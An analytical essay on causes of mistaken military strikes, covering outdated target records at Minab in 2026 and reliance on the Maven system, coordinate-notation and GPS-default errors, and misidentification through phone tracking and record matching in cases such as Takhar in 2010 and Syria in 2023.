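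According to a CNN report of 7 July, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving most fixed sites unverified. This order makes sense for protecting US forces, because launchers move and air defences shoot back. It does less to protect civilians, because a strike based on an old record of a building can hit people who have since moved in, while one based on an old record of a mobile launcher will often hit empty ground.

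### Whether commanders had been warned

Bloomberg and CNN give different accounts of why nobody acted on the age of the Minab record. Officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

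CNN's three sources said the military's targeting systems included alerts that target information needed rechecking, and that senior commanders approved strikes despite them. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Straight Arrow News, the outdated intelligence came from the MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS.

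Both accounts can be true, because they concern different people and perhaps different software. If the alerts appeared in the databases but not in Maven, staff using Maven would have seen a list without warnings and could have concluded that somebody had checked it. Senior commanders who knew the records were old could have decided to go ahead. Each group may also have assumed that the other was handling the problem.

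The two accounts would be harder to reconcile if the alerts appeared in Maven. Aydogan describes them as part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform", and the former defense official quoted by Reader Supported News said that agencies build target databases on Maven. If these are the same system, the staff were right to expect warnings, and the main fault lies with the commanders who set them aside. The Minab record as it stood on 28 February and a log of who opened it and which alerts they saw would settle this.

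The sources' interests also matter, because blaming software takes some pressure off officers, and blaming senior commanders takes some off the analysts who maintain the databases. CNN's account is the more serious accusation, since it describes people who knowingly accepted a risk. It is also more specific about who made the decision, though neither account names anyone.

Even if CNN's account is right, the commanders may not have had a reason to single out the school. Many of the records for the opening strikes were old, so a warning about age would have applied to a large number of targets. Most of those records were probably still correct, and someone in a hurry could easily have treated the alerts as routine. The analyst's 2019 note was much more useful because it described physical changes at this site. But according to both outlets' sources, it never reached the main database, and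 no one has reported that commanders saw it.

This doesn't excuse setting the alerts aside. An alert about age means the record needs checking, and an analyst who had looked at a current picture of the Minab site would have seen the school's entrances and painted yard. As in Belgrade, a doubt about the record would have been enough to stop the strike if somebody had been required to resolve it before the launch.

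A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting flawed intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to rely on them in ways the contracts do not cover.

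Palantir's denial is plausible, since the wrong entry was in the military's own database and nobody has shown that Maven altered it. But whatever the company's contractual duties were, Maven's design may still have encouraged staff to trust an unverified list. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that such a check was technically possible.

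### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to attacks based on outdated records. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An attacker can therefore break the law without intending to harm civilians. The US statement that it does not target civilians responds to an accusation of deliberate attack, but not to an accusation that it failed to check the target.

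Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued on 12 March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Its argument depended on press reports of the preliminary inquiry. Bloomberg reported that the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not met its duty to check, as far as feasible, whether the school was a military target, and judged that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about another US attack on the same day, which Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* identifies as the strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 21 people.

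This conclusion depends on the finding about negligence, because carelessness alone generally does not make an attack a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission is an investigative body, and its finding does not establish which individuals knew what. The US Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report.

The United States' best defence is that feasibility depends on circumstances. Commanders wanted to strike before Iran could respond, and they had more targets than their analysts could recheck in time. This argument would be strong for a launcher that appeared an hour before the attack, but it is much weaker for a fixed building that had been in the database for years and had changed about a decade earlier in ways visible to satellites. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at the Center for Strategic and International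 Studies, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of potential targets and that the lesson was to review it periodically and more closely.

### The Pentagon's unreleased report

Central Command has had investigators' findings since April, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Within a week of the attack, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, a review of a strike's results, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon then gave a separate investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general's team interviewed service members involved in the strike and submitted an initial version of its report.

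Three sources told Cohen that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources called its absence unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One said leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's third-stage review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated them. Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency, and its director later lost his job.

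A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because agencies that might have contributed to the mistake should not review it. The Defense Intelligence Agency helps build the target databases, so this is a reasonable concern. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time, and the conflict of interest would not explain why only a handful of officers could read the interviews. US forces were still striking Iran, and the officers choosing targets could have used that information to avoid a similar mistake. The official said Central Command had kept the report because the failures went back years and needed more examination.

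On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Sen. Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school stayed on the list after US intelligence had warned that it should be removed. The letter's wording is stronger than Bloomberg's account, in which the analyst recorded changes to the site. One of the most important facts the report could establish is whether the analyst also recommended taking the school off the list.

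In mid-October, The Straits Times ran a Bloomberg story, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Anonymous sources said Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff of plans to hold the investigation's report until after the congressional elections at the earliest, but that nobody had made a final decision on timing. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and it had no updates. Other officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

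The report was not known to have been released when Truthout published its article on the wedding strike, about ten months into the war. Congress may still obtain it. The House committee's defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was unfinished. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release. Democrats, who won control of both houses in November, have signalled that they will investigate the administration's handling of the war, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

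## Coordinate errors and device defaults

The error at Minab was in the record of what stood at the target. In other strikes, people knew what they wanted to hit but sent the weapon to the wrong position. The CIA officer who misplaced the Belgrade target had to estimate its position from street numbers. Troops in combat more often read a position off a device, such as a satellite-navigation receiver, a radar or a camera, and they can still get the wrong position from it when it works as designed.

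### Ways of writing a position

Latitude is the angle north or south of the equator, and longitude is the angle east or west of a line through Greenwich. One degree of latitude covers about 111 km, so locating a building takes small fractions of a degree. People write these fractions in three common ways. Degrees-minutes-seconds divides a degree into 60 minutes and a minute into 60 seconds. Decimal minutes replaces the seconds with a decimal fraction of a minute, and decimal degrees writes the whole fraction of a degree as a decimal. The latitude 34°30'30" is the same as 34°30.50' and 34.5083°.

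Mistakes happen when someone reads digits written in one notation as if they belonged to another. This is easy to do over a radio, where a speaker may give 34°30'30" as just "thirty-four, thirty, thirty". A listener who expects decimal minutes may write 34°30.30'. Thirty seconds is half a minute, so that point is a fifth of a minute of latitude, or about 370 metres, too far south. This is slightly more than the distance between the Chinese embassy and the building the CIA meant to hit. A listener who expects decimal degrees may write 34.3030°, which is about 23 km too far south. The 370-metre error is more dangerous, because a crew will probably notice a target 23 km from the fighting.

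Ground forces often use the Military Grid Reference System, which gives positions as distances instead of angles. The reference 42S WD 4235 1862, for example, marks a point east of Kabul. In it, 42S is a zone of the earth's surface and WD is a square within that zone, 100 km on each side. The last two groups give the distance from the square's western edge (the easting) and southern edge (the northing), here in units of 10 metres, so the easting 4235 means 42.35 km. Swapping two digits and typing 4325 moves the point 900 metres east.

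| Sender's position | Position entered | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 34°30'30" | 34°30.30' | about 370 m |
| 34°30'30" | 34.3030° | about 23 km |
| Easting 4235 | Easting 4325 | 900 m |
| Easting 4235 | Easting 4253 | 180 m |

Bank card and book numbers include a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others, which helps computers detect errors such as swapped digits. A simple version for the easting 4235 would multiply its digits by 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results to get 47, divide by 11 and keep the remainder, which is 3. For 4325, the total is 48 and the remainder is 4. If the sender transmitted 4235 with the check digit 3 and someone entered 4325 with the same check digit, the computer would reject it.

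None of the four formats includes a check digit. Any combination of digits within range is a real place on the earth, so none can be treated as invalid, as unissued bank card numbers can. People also shorten coordinates, and a check digit for the full reference would not match the shortened one. Dropping the last digit from each half of a grid reference, for example, gives the same location to the nearest 100 metres. Minutes and seconds offer some protection because they stop at 59. A reader who takes 34°30.75' for 30 minutes and 75 seconds should see that something is wrong. But any number of seconds is also a valid decimal, so misreading seconds as a decimal part of a minute produces no obvious error.

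Coordinates also depend on a map datum, the model of the earth's size, shape and position that mapmakers measure from. The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses a worldwide datum called WGS 84, while many older national maps use local ones. The same latitude and longitude can mark points up to several hundred metres apart on two datums, and a reader can't tell from the coordinates alone which datum the mapmaker used.

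In combat, people have copied coordinates by hand under pressure. Route Fifty's *GAO cites barriers in military communications* (2004) quotes Neal Curtin of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. He described aircrews writing coordinates on boards on their knees, reading them back for confirmation and then typing them into the weapons, which took as many as 51 keystrokes. If a person mistypes one key in a thousand, about 5 percent of 51-keystroke entries will contain an error before anyone checks them.

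### A new battery near Kandahar, 2001

On 5 December 2001, a US B-52 bomber attacking the Taliban north of Kandahar dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American troops and their Afghan allies, killing three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan fighters. Pentagon officials counted 19 wounded Americans that day (*Defense Department Report, December 5*). Loeb's *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002) gives 20, and also reports 18 wounded Afghans. Hamid Karzai, soon to become Afghanistan's interim leader, was at the command post, and Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) lists him among the injured.

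Loeb's explanation comes from an unnamed senior defence official. An Air Force combat controller, whose job was to direct aircraft from the ground, used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. He first calculated it in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18 fighter. A few minutes later the B-52 arrived, and its crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the receiver's battery died. The receiver was programmed to show its own position when it started up after a battery change. The controller did not know this and gave the bomber the position on the screen.

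The device correctly displayed its own position, but its user assumed it was still showing the Taliban's. Reading the coordinates back or using a check digit would only have confirmed that the crew had copied them correctly.

The controller would probably have noticed the mistake if he had compared the new position with the one he had calculated for the F/A-18. But the B-52 needed the coordinates in a different format, so he had to repeat the calculation, and the two results were hard to compare. Few people can see at a glance that 34°30'30" and 34.5083° are equal.

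Comparing the target's location with the troops' own position would have been even simpler. In close air support, which means air attacks near friendly troops, the controller gives the crew both the target's location and the position of friendly troops in the area, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003). If the two are the same, something is wrong, and a computer could refuse to continue until somebody explained the match. Loeb's source did not discuss whether the B-52 crew had the troops' position.

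The battery explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Central Command declined to comment to Loeb because it had not finished reviewing its investigation. The case was still under review on 29 March 2002, when the military released findings on other incidents, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Death of U.S. soldier in Operation Anaconda investigated as friendly fire* (2002). Accounts also differ on where the bomb fell. At its first briefing, the Pentagon said it exploded about 100 metres from the troops, while Loeb wrote that it hit their command post. Loeb's version fits the battery explanation better, since a satellite-guided bomb aimed at the controller's own coordinates should land very close to him. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* describes the receiver transmitting the position to the bomber. This is probably shorthand, because GAO found that controllers in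 Afghanistan mainly passed targets to aircraft by voice.

Loeb's source called the error understandable and thought troops should be taught what the receiver does after a battery change. Training would help, but a controller under fire can forget it. He would not have to remember if the receiver started with an empty screen or required him to confirm that the position shown was the receiver's own.

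A warning that nobody has to acknowledge may not be enough. *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents* (Johnson, Shea and Holloway) describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995. About half an hour after the ship left port, its navigation equipment lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction. The equipment was designed to sound a warning for about a second and display the letters "DR". The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. Wind and sea carried the ship 17 miles from where the equipment showed it to be. As a safeguard, the master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the plot repeated the error it was supposed to catch, as did the databases consulted before the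 Belgrade bombing.

### Changes to training and equipment

GAO reviewed close air support at the request of two members of Congress who were worried about friendly-fire deaths. It found that the military services trained controllers to different standards, and that many of the soldiers, pilots and controllers it interviewed felt badly prepared. US controllers passed target information in a nine-line message, while other NATO forces used fifteen lines. The Pentagon had a plan for a common controller certification, but the services could not agree on what to include and had completed only 3 of the plan's 15 actions. GAO recommended giving Joint Forces Command the authority to settle such disputes, and the Pentagon accepted its recommendations.

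The proposed equipment would let a controller send target information straight to an aircraft's computer. Marine Corps officials told GAO that this could cut the time needed to send and verify coordinates from about seven minutes to less than one. In tests at an Army training centre in February 2002, controllers made the correct attack decision 89 to 93 percent of the time with digital equipment, compared with 67 percent when they used sight and voice. But none of the six types of aircraft GAO examined could receive digital messages from another service's controllers, and the Pentagon did not expect a common system before 2007.

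Digital messages remove copying errors, such as the swapped digits in the grid example, but near Kandahar they would have sent the controller's own position to the bomber faster. Laser rangefinders, which the services were also buying, are more relevant to the Kandahar error. They measure the distance to a target, and a controller who knows that an outpost is a kilometre away can see that coordinates matching his own position are wrong.

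### Satellite phones in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US forces carried out 50 strikes on senior Iraqi leaders, often locating them by their satellite phones. None killed its target, but the strikes killed dozens of civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *U.S.: Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003). VOA reported the civilian toll as nearly 100.

The phones, made for the Thuraya network, contained a GPS chip that US intelligence could track. *Off Target*, the full Human Rights Watch report, gives the tracking accuracy as a radius of 100 metres. A passage reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attributes this figure to the manufacturer and puts the area in which a caller could have been at 31,400 square metres. If a house and its yard take up 300 square metres, about a hundred homes would fit in that area.

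The phone data placed the caller only within a circle, and Human Rights Watch accuses the planners of aiming at its centre as if it were a known location. This is an easy mistake to make because a latitude written to four decimal places specifies a position to within about 11 metres, even if the measurement behind it could be off by 100. A guided bomb will then precisely hit a point that may be several houses away from the caller. Planners could have checked by drawing the circle on a recent image and counting the buildings inside it. If there was more than one, they needed independent evidence of which to hit.

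The Pentagon maintained that it had such evidence and did not rely on the phone signals alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. This defence is reasonable in principle, because an informant who knew the house could have picked it out of the hundred. Human Rights Watch considers the supporting intelligence inadequate, and that is hard to dispute after 50 strikes without a success. But the record doesn't show how many of the strikes failed because of the 100-metre radius. A leader could also have driven away between the call and the explosion, and then even a bomb aimed at the phone's exact position would have hit an empty room or whoever was still there.

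### Artillery fire on Beit Hanoun, 2006

On 8 November 2006, Israeli artillery shells hit homes in Beit Hanoun, a town in the northern Gaza Strip. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2006) reported 19 deaths, and the group's *Indiscriminate Fire* later reported 23 deaths and at least 40 people wounded. The Israeli military's chief lawyer, Avichai Mendelblit, cited 21 deaths when he ruled on the case, according to Ynet's *No investigation into deadly shelling of Beit Hanoun in 2006*.

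Yoav Galant, the general in charge of Israel's southern command, told Israeli television that the gunners had aimed 500 metres from where the shells landed (Harel, Issacharoff and Benn, 2006, *Shells Were Aimed 500 Meters from Houses in Beit Hanoun*). An internal inquiry then blamed an electronic card in the battery's Shilem guidance system. According to Harel's *IDF Inquiry*, the card was a five-day-old replacement and had fed wrong coordinates into the system. The army had used Shilem for about 30 years and knew of no earlier failure of this kind.

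The article's headline calls this a radar malfunction, and Galant had listed the radar's reading of where the shells landed as one possible cause. Artillery units use such radars to correct their aim. If a radar reports the wrong place, the gunners will adjust their fire away from the target. The gunners had 30 years of experience to support their assumption that the coordinates were right, but that experience came before the card was changed. A trial shot into open ground, with a drone or an observer recording where it landed, would have tested the new card without relying on the radar.

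The Independent's *Israeli military inquiry clears soldiers of killing 21* reports that the shelling killed at least 13 members of the Athamneh family, many of them as they tried to flee into the street after the first shell hit their home. An observer who saw that shell land and could stop the guns might also have prevented most of those deaths.

Mendelblit decided that no military police investigation was necessary, because a rare malfunction had caused the deaths. Human Rights Watch objected that the army's inquiry had not addressed whether the attack was lawful or who was responsible. This objection stands even if the army was right that a faulty card sent the shells astray, because commanders had still chosen to fire at a point 500 metres from homes, where an aiming error of that size could kill families. Israel suspended artillery fire into Gaza after the attack. This protected people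 there more than repairing one card, because it also covered faults that nobody had found yet.

### An invisible strobe in Zabul, 2014

On 9 June 2014, a US B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs on US and Afghan troops in Zabul province, southern Afghanistan. Five American soldiers and one Afghan died. Their force had finished clearing an area of Taliban and was waiting for helicopters when it came under fire. The soldiers wore infrared strobes, which are visible only with suitable equipment.

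Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that six soldiers climbed a ridge to get a better position against the attackers but did not tell their commander. According to the investigators' timeline in Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014), the bomber's crew reported muzzle flashes near the friendly position at 7:54 p.m. The controller replied that friendly troops had strobes and that any position without them was the enemy's. He asked whether the crew could see strobes on the ridge. "Negative IR strobes," they answered, and he began preparing the authorisation to strike.

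The crew was looking through a Sniper pod, a camera system for finding and tracking targets, which could not detect the strobes. The aircrew, the controller and the ground commander all believed that it could, and the crew had told the controller so, according to Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan friendly fire incident*. The pod would have shown no strobes whether the people on the ridge were friends or enemies, but everyone involved took the lack of strobes as proof that they were enemies.

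The crew could have tested the pod by pointing it at the main group of soldiers, about 150 metres away, whose position was not in doubt, and looking for their strobes. Seeing none, they would have known that the pod could not settle who was on the ridge. The crew also looked through night-vision goggles, which can detect the strobes, but The Washington Times (2015) reported that the bomber was flying too high for the goggles to work. Seeing no lights through them was therefore not evidence either, though it must have seemed like a second confirmation.

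Better preparation might not have corrected the belief about the pod. The forum thread *Why not the B-1 instead of the A-10* (waveshaper, 2014) includes a passage that appears to come from the investigation. It describes the belief as common among aviators, controllers and ground units, and adds that the relevant publications did not mention the pod's limit. To correct the belief, someone had to test the pod against a strobe and write down the result.

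Investigators for Central Command also faulted the controller and the ground commander for confusing friendly and enemy positions. The head of the Army's special operations command cleared two of the Green Berets involved, which The Washington Times (2014) described as effectively rejecting the findings about them. Some critics blamed the decision to use a high-flying bomber for this kind of mission. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) reports the crews' response that other aircraft carrying the pod have the same limitation. The crews are right about the pod, but the critics have a point about altitude, because a crew flying low enough to use the goggles could have seen the strobes.

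## Mistaken identity: names, phone numbers and record matching

A strike aimed at a satellite phone can hit the house where the phone is and still kill the wrong person, because the phone's position doesn't show who is holding it. To attack a particular person, intelligence staff have to decide which of the names, phone numbers and sightings in their files belong to him. This task, called entity resolution, also applies to objects, such as a white Corolla in a city full of them or an aircraft whose track number a computer has used before.

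Armed forces keep most of their matching methods secret, but civilian agencies publish theirs. Many use a model for linking records that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Smith and Elliot treat it as the classical approach. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how officials use the model, through software called Splink, to find records of the same person in prison, probation and court systems.

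### How software matches two records

The software compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 100 percent because people move, people use nicknames and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. When a field agrees, its match weight is log2(m/u), and each point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

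In Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, for example, two records of the same person have the same date of birth about 98 percent of the time. Two strangers share a date of birth about one time in 10,000 if their ages are spread evenly over 30 years. The first figure divided by the second is 9,800, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a weight of about 13. Agreement on sex adds about one point, because half of all strangers would also agree. When a field disagrees, the software uses the chances of disagreement instead, and the weight is usually negative.

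The software adds the weights to a starting weight, which reflects how likely any two records are to match before anyone compares them. In a worked example from Splink's documentation, the total is 9.48, which corresponds to a match probability of about 99.9 percent.

| Evidence | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | −6.67 | about 1 to 100 |
| First name | +4.74 | multiplied by 27 |
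| Surname | +6.49 | multiplied by 90 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 | divided by 4 |
| City | −1.12 | divided by 2 |
| Email address | +8.00 | multiplied by 256 |
| Total | 9.48 (parts are rounded) | about 700 to 1 |

Much of the confidence in this match comes from the email address. Without it, the probability of a match would be about 74 percent. If the address were shared by a whole family, the other fields would not be enough to identify the person.

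Record matching also requires a threshold, and the Ministry of Justice treats any two records above a set match probability as one person, who is given a new identifier. If the threshold is too low, different people's records are merged, and if it is too high, one person's records stay unlinked. When two men's records are merged, reports about one look like corroborating evidence against the other, as with buildings in a target folder.

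Names are unreliable partly because people spell them differently when converting them from one alphabet to another. Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels, so a translator has to supply them. US Central Command's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), on a strike that killed a Syrian civilian, gives his name as Lutfi Hasan Masto. The Washington Post (2024) calls him Lotfi Hassan Misto, and Army Times (2024) has Lufti instead of Lutfi. The first two versions differ in all three names, so a program that requires exact matches would count three mismatches. A more tolerant program would match the two versions, but it would also match more records of other men with similar names.

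Many people also share the same name, even when it is spelled correctly. A match on a rare surname is good evidence that two records describe the same person, but a match on a surname that a tenth of the district uses is not. Dates of birth have a similar weakness where records are poor. Splink's documentation mentions clerks entering 1 January when they don't know the date, so two men may have the same date in their files only because their real birth dates were unknown.

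A phone number identifies a SIM card, the removable chip that connects a phone to its network. Only one subscriber has a number at a time, so it looks much more reliable than a name, but people lend and sell SIM cards. If one in ten cards in a file has changed hands since analysts recorded its user, the file lists the wrong person for one in ten cards, and checking the numbers again will not reveal the errors.

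The model also assumes that the fields are independent, so each agreement counts as new evidence. This assumption fails for relatives. Two brothers may share a surname, a home village and a phone, and know many of the same people. If one is a militant, the other will match his file far better than a stranger would, and software that adds the weights as if the fields were independent will greatly overstate the probability that the two are the same person.

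### Why most matches can be wrong

Adding match weights applies Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80 percent.

```
odds after the evidence  =  odds before the evidence  ×  m / u
```

Suppose one wanted man lives in a region of a million people. Analysts have a description of his movements and phone calls that is certain to fit him and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of fitting anyone else. If they search the whole region, they should expect to match the wanted man and about 20 innocent people, so the probability that any given match is the wanted man is about 5 percent.

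The formula gives the same answer. Before the evidence, the odds are 1 to 999,999. The description multiplies them by 50,000, which brings them to about 1 to 20.

In this case, a person who fits the one-in-50,000 description has about a 95 percent chance of being innocent, because there are so many innocent people. An analyst may mistake the one-in-50,000 figure, which is the chance that an innocent person fits the description, for the chance that a person who fits it is innocent.

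Analysts could reach 99 percent certainty with a second, independent clue, but it would have to be about 2,000 times more likely for the wanted man than for an innocent one. They could also start with a smaller group. If a reliable tip places him in a village of 500 people, the same description gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of a match, or 99 percent. But the improvement comes entirely from the tip, and if he has left the village, everyone there who fits the description is innocent.

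The one-in-50,000 figure also applies to a typical stranger. It is much too low for a cousin, a former comrade or a politician who talks to militants, because these people are in contact with the wanted man for ordinary reasons. A search through his phone calls will also find them first.

### The Takhar strike, September 2010

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft attacked a six-vehicle convoy in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan and hit one car. ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country, said it had targeted Takhar's deputy shadow governor, an official in the Taliban's parallel administration. In its first statement, reproduced in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), ISAF said 8 to 12 insurgents were dead or injured.

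Afghan officials and survivors said instead that the convoy belonged to Abdul Wahid Khorasani, a candidate for parliament, who was wounded in the attack. His uncle Zabet Amanullah, who was helping with his campaign, died. NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) reports 10 deaths, while Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) reports 8.

Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, investigated the strike and interviewed survivors, police, senior Afghan officials and officers of the US Special Forces unit that carried it out. Clark (2011) argued in *The Takhar attack* that the unit had treated two men as one person. One, Muhammad Amin, was the Taliban's deputy shadow governor, and the other, Amanullah, was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

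*Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (emptywheel, 2011) quotes her findings at the greatest length. Information from a prisoner in US custody led the unit to identify his relative Amin as the deputy shadow governor. By monitoring mobile phones, analysts mapped a group of people linked to the Taliban and to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that somebody had passed him the SIM card for that number, and that he now used it under the name Zabet Amanullah.

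The simpler explanation was that the man using Amanullah's phone and name was Amanullah. Analysts are right to allow for SIM cards changing hands, but a call between two numbers is normally evidence of two people. To treat them as one person, the analysts needed evidence that the card had changed hands, and the public record doesn't show what evidence they had.

The military emphasised that it had tracked the man for nearly six months. Long surveillance helps only if it produces evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah had kept in contact with some Taliban fighters. His phone would therefore have connected to militants whether Amin or Amanullah was using it, so m and u for those calls were close to each other. Six months of similar calls could have added many records without making the identification much more certain.

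Other evidence would have separated the two men. Amanullah lived openly in Kabul, where he studied English and computing and part-owned a pharmacy, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*. Passport stamps put him in India for medical treatment at a time when US intelligence believed its target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. Somebody else could have been using his phone while he was away, but an analyst who knew about the trip would have had to explain how one man could be in both places.

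Amin said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. This is a militant's own account, but the military was well placed to check it because it was monitoring Amanullah's phone. If the records show the call, Amin must have been using another phone, which makes it very hard to argue that he had taken over Amanullah's.

Clark found that the analysts had never looked into the life of the real Amanullah, though any local official could have told them that he and Amin were different people. When she pressed the unit's officers about his existence, they told her that they had been "targeting the telephones", not a name. This helps explain how they overlooked him, but tracking a phone identifies a target only if somebody knows whose phone it is. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier guessed that intelligence staff shortened "Amanullah" to "Amin", but the officers'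 account suggests that the error came from tracking phones.

ISAF reviewed the strike within ten days, with Afghan interior and defence ministry officials on the team. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) quotes the team's leader, the Italian brigadier general Luigi Scollo, as "very confident" that the target had been in the car and was dead. The team could not rule out civilian deaths. It watched the aircraft's video and saw no campaign material on the outside of the car, but that is weak evidence of who was inside.

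Scollo also wondered why an election official or candidate would travel with "a known terrorist". The question assumed that the analysts had identified the passenger correctly. If they had the wrong man, the trip was not odd, because the passenger was travelling with his nephew to the nephew's rallies.

After Clark's report came out in May 2011, the NATO spokesman John Dorrian told NPR that the dead man was Amin, "also known as Zabet Amanullah", and that several sources of intelligence confirmed it. The military said it had conclusive proof that it could not publish without exposing its methods. In *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), Dorrian added that a family member had confirmed the identification. He did not say whose relative this was or what the relative had been asked, and Amanullah's family could have truthfully confirmed that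 Zabet Amanullah was dead without confirming that he was Amin. If the other evidence included the phone going silent, that would not have identified the dead man either, because the phone would have gone silent whichever man was carrying it.

The best evidence against the military's account is that Amin was alive. Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard University, interviewed him in Pakistan early in 2011 and told NPR that the man carried identity papers in Amin's name and matched the details the Americans had. An impostor could have carried such papers, but in a reply quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), the network said it had also checked the Special Forces' biographical details against the man's own account and two independent sources.

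Clark's account is much better supported. Others can check her biographies of the two men, while the military asked the public to accept secret proof that Amanullah, who had a passport, a pharmacy and a well-known family, was another man's alias. Some facts remain unclear. The press account that quotes Dorrian on the family member also reports, as one of Clark's findings, that a Taliban leader in Takhar had used Amanullah's name. If he did, that would explain how the analysts confused the men, but it would not make Amanullah a Taliban official.

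The mistake also affected how the military saw the other people in the car. Clark asked US military lawyers whether being near somebody on the target list was enough to turn a presumed civilian into a presumed fighter. If so, one wrong match can make everybody in a vehicle look like a militant. ISAF at first described all the casualties as insurgents.

Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2014) describes NATO documents suggesting that locating a phone was sometimes enough to trigger an attack. A secret British report from October 2010, the month after the Takhar strike, called the search for Taliban phone signals central to the success of operations. That may well be true, but it does not show how often the person holding the phone was the intended target.

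### A shepherd in Syria, May 2023

On 3 May 2023, a US drone killed Lotfi Misto, 56, while he was tending his animals in Qorqanya, a town in northwest Syria. US officials said the strike had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. Within days, relatives and neighbours told the Associated Press that Misto raised sheep, chickens and cattle and had nothing to do with armed groups, according to Army Times.

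A year later, CENTCOM acknowledged that they were right. General Michael Kurilla, its commander, had ordered a formal investigation on 6 June 2023. Brigadier General John Cogbill led it with a team of ten who had not been directly involved in the strike. They interviewed more than forty witnesses, sought information from non-governmental organisations and had training in cognitive bias. They finished on 15 November, and on 2 May 2024 CENTCOM released the main finding, that US forces had misidentified their target and killed a civilian instead.

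CENTCOM did not explain how the mistake happened, because many of the facts are classified. Staff could have linked a phone to the wrong man, or correctly identified their target and then followed the wrong man from the air. These errors need different remedies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvements CENTCOM promised address the error that killed Misto. CENTCOM also concluded that the strike complied with the law of war. That is possible if its staff took feasible precautions, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did without the facts.

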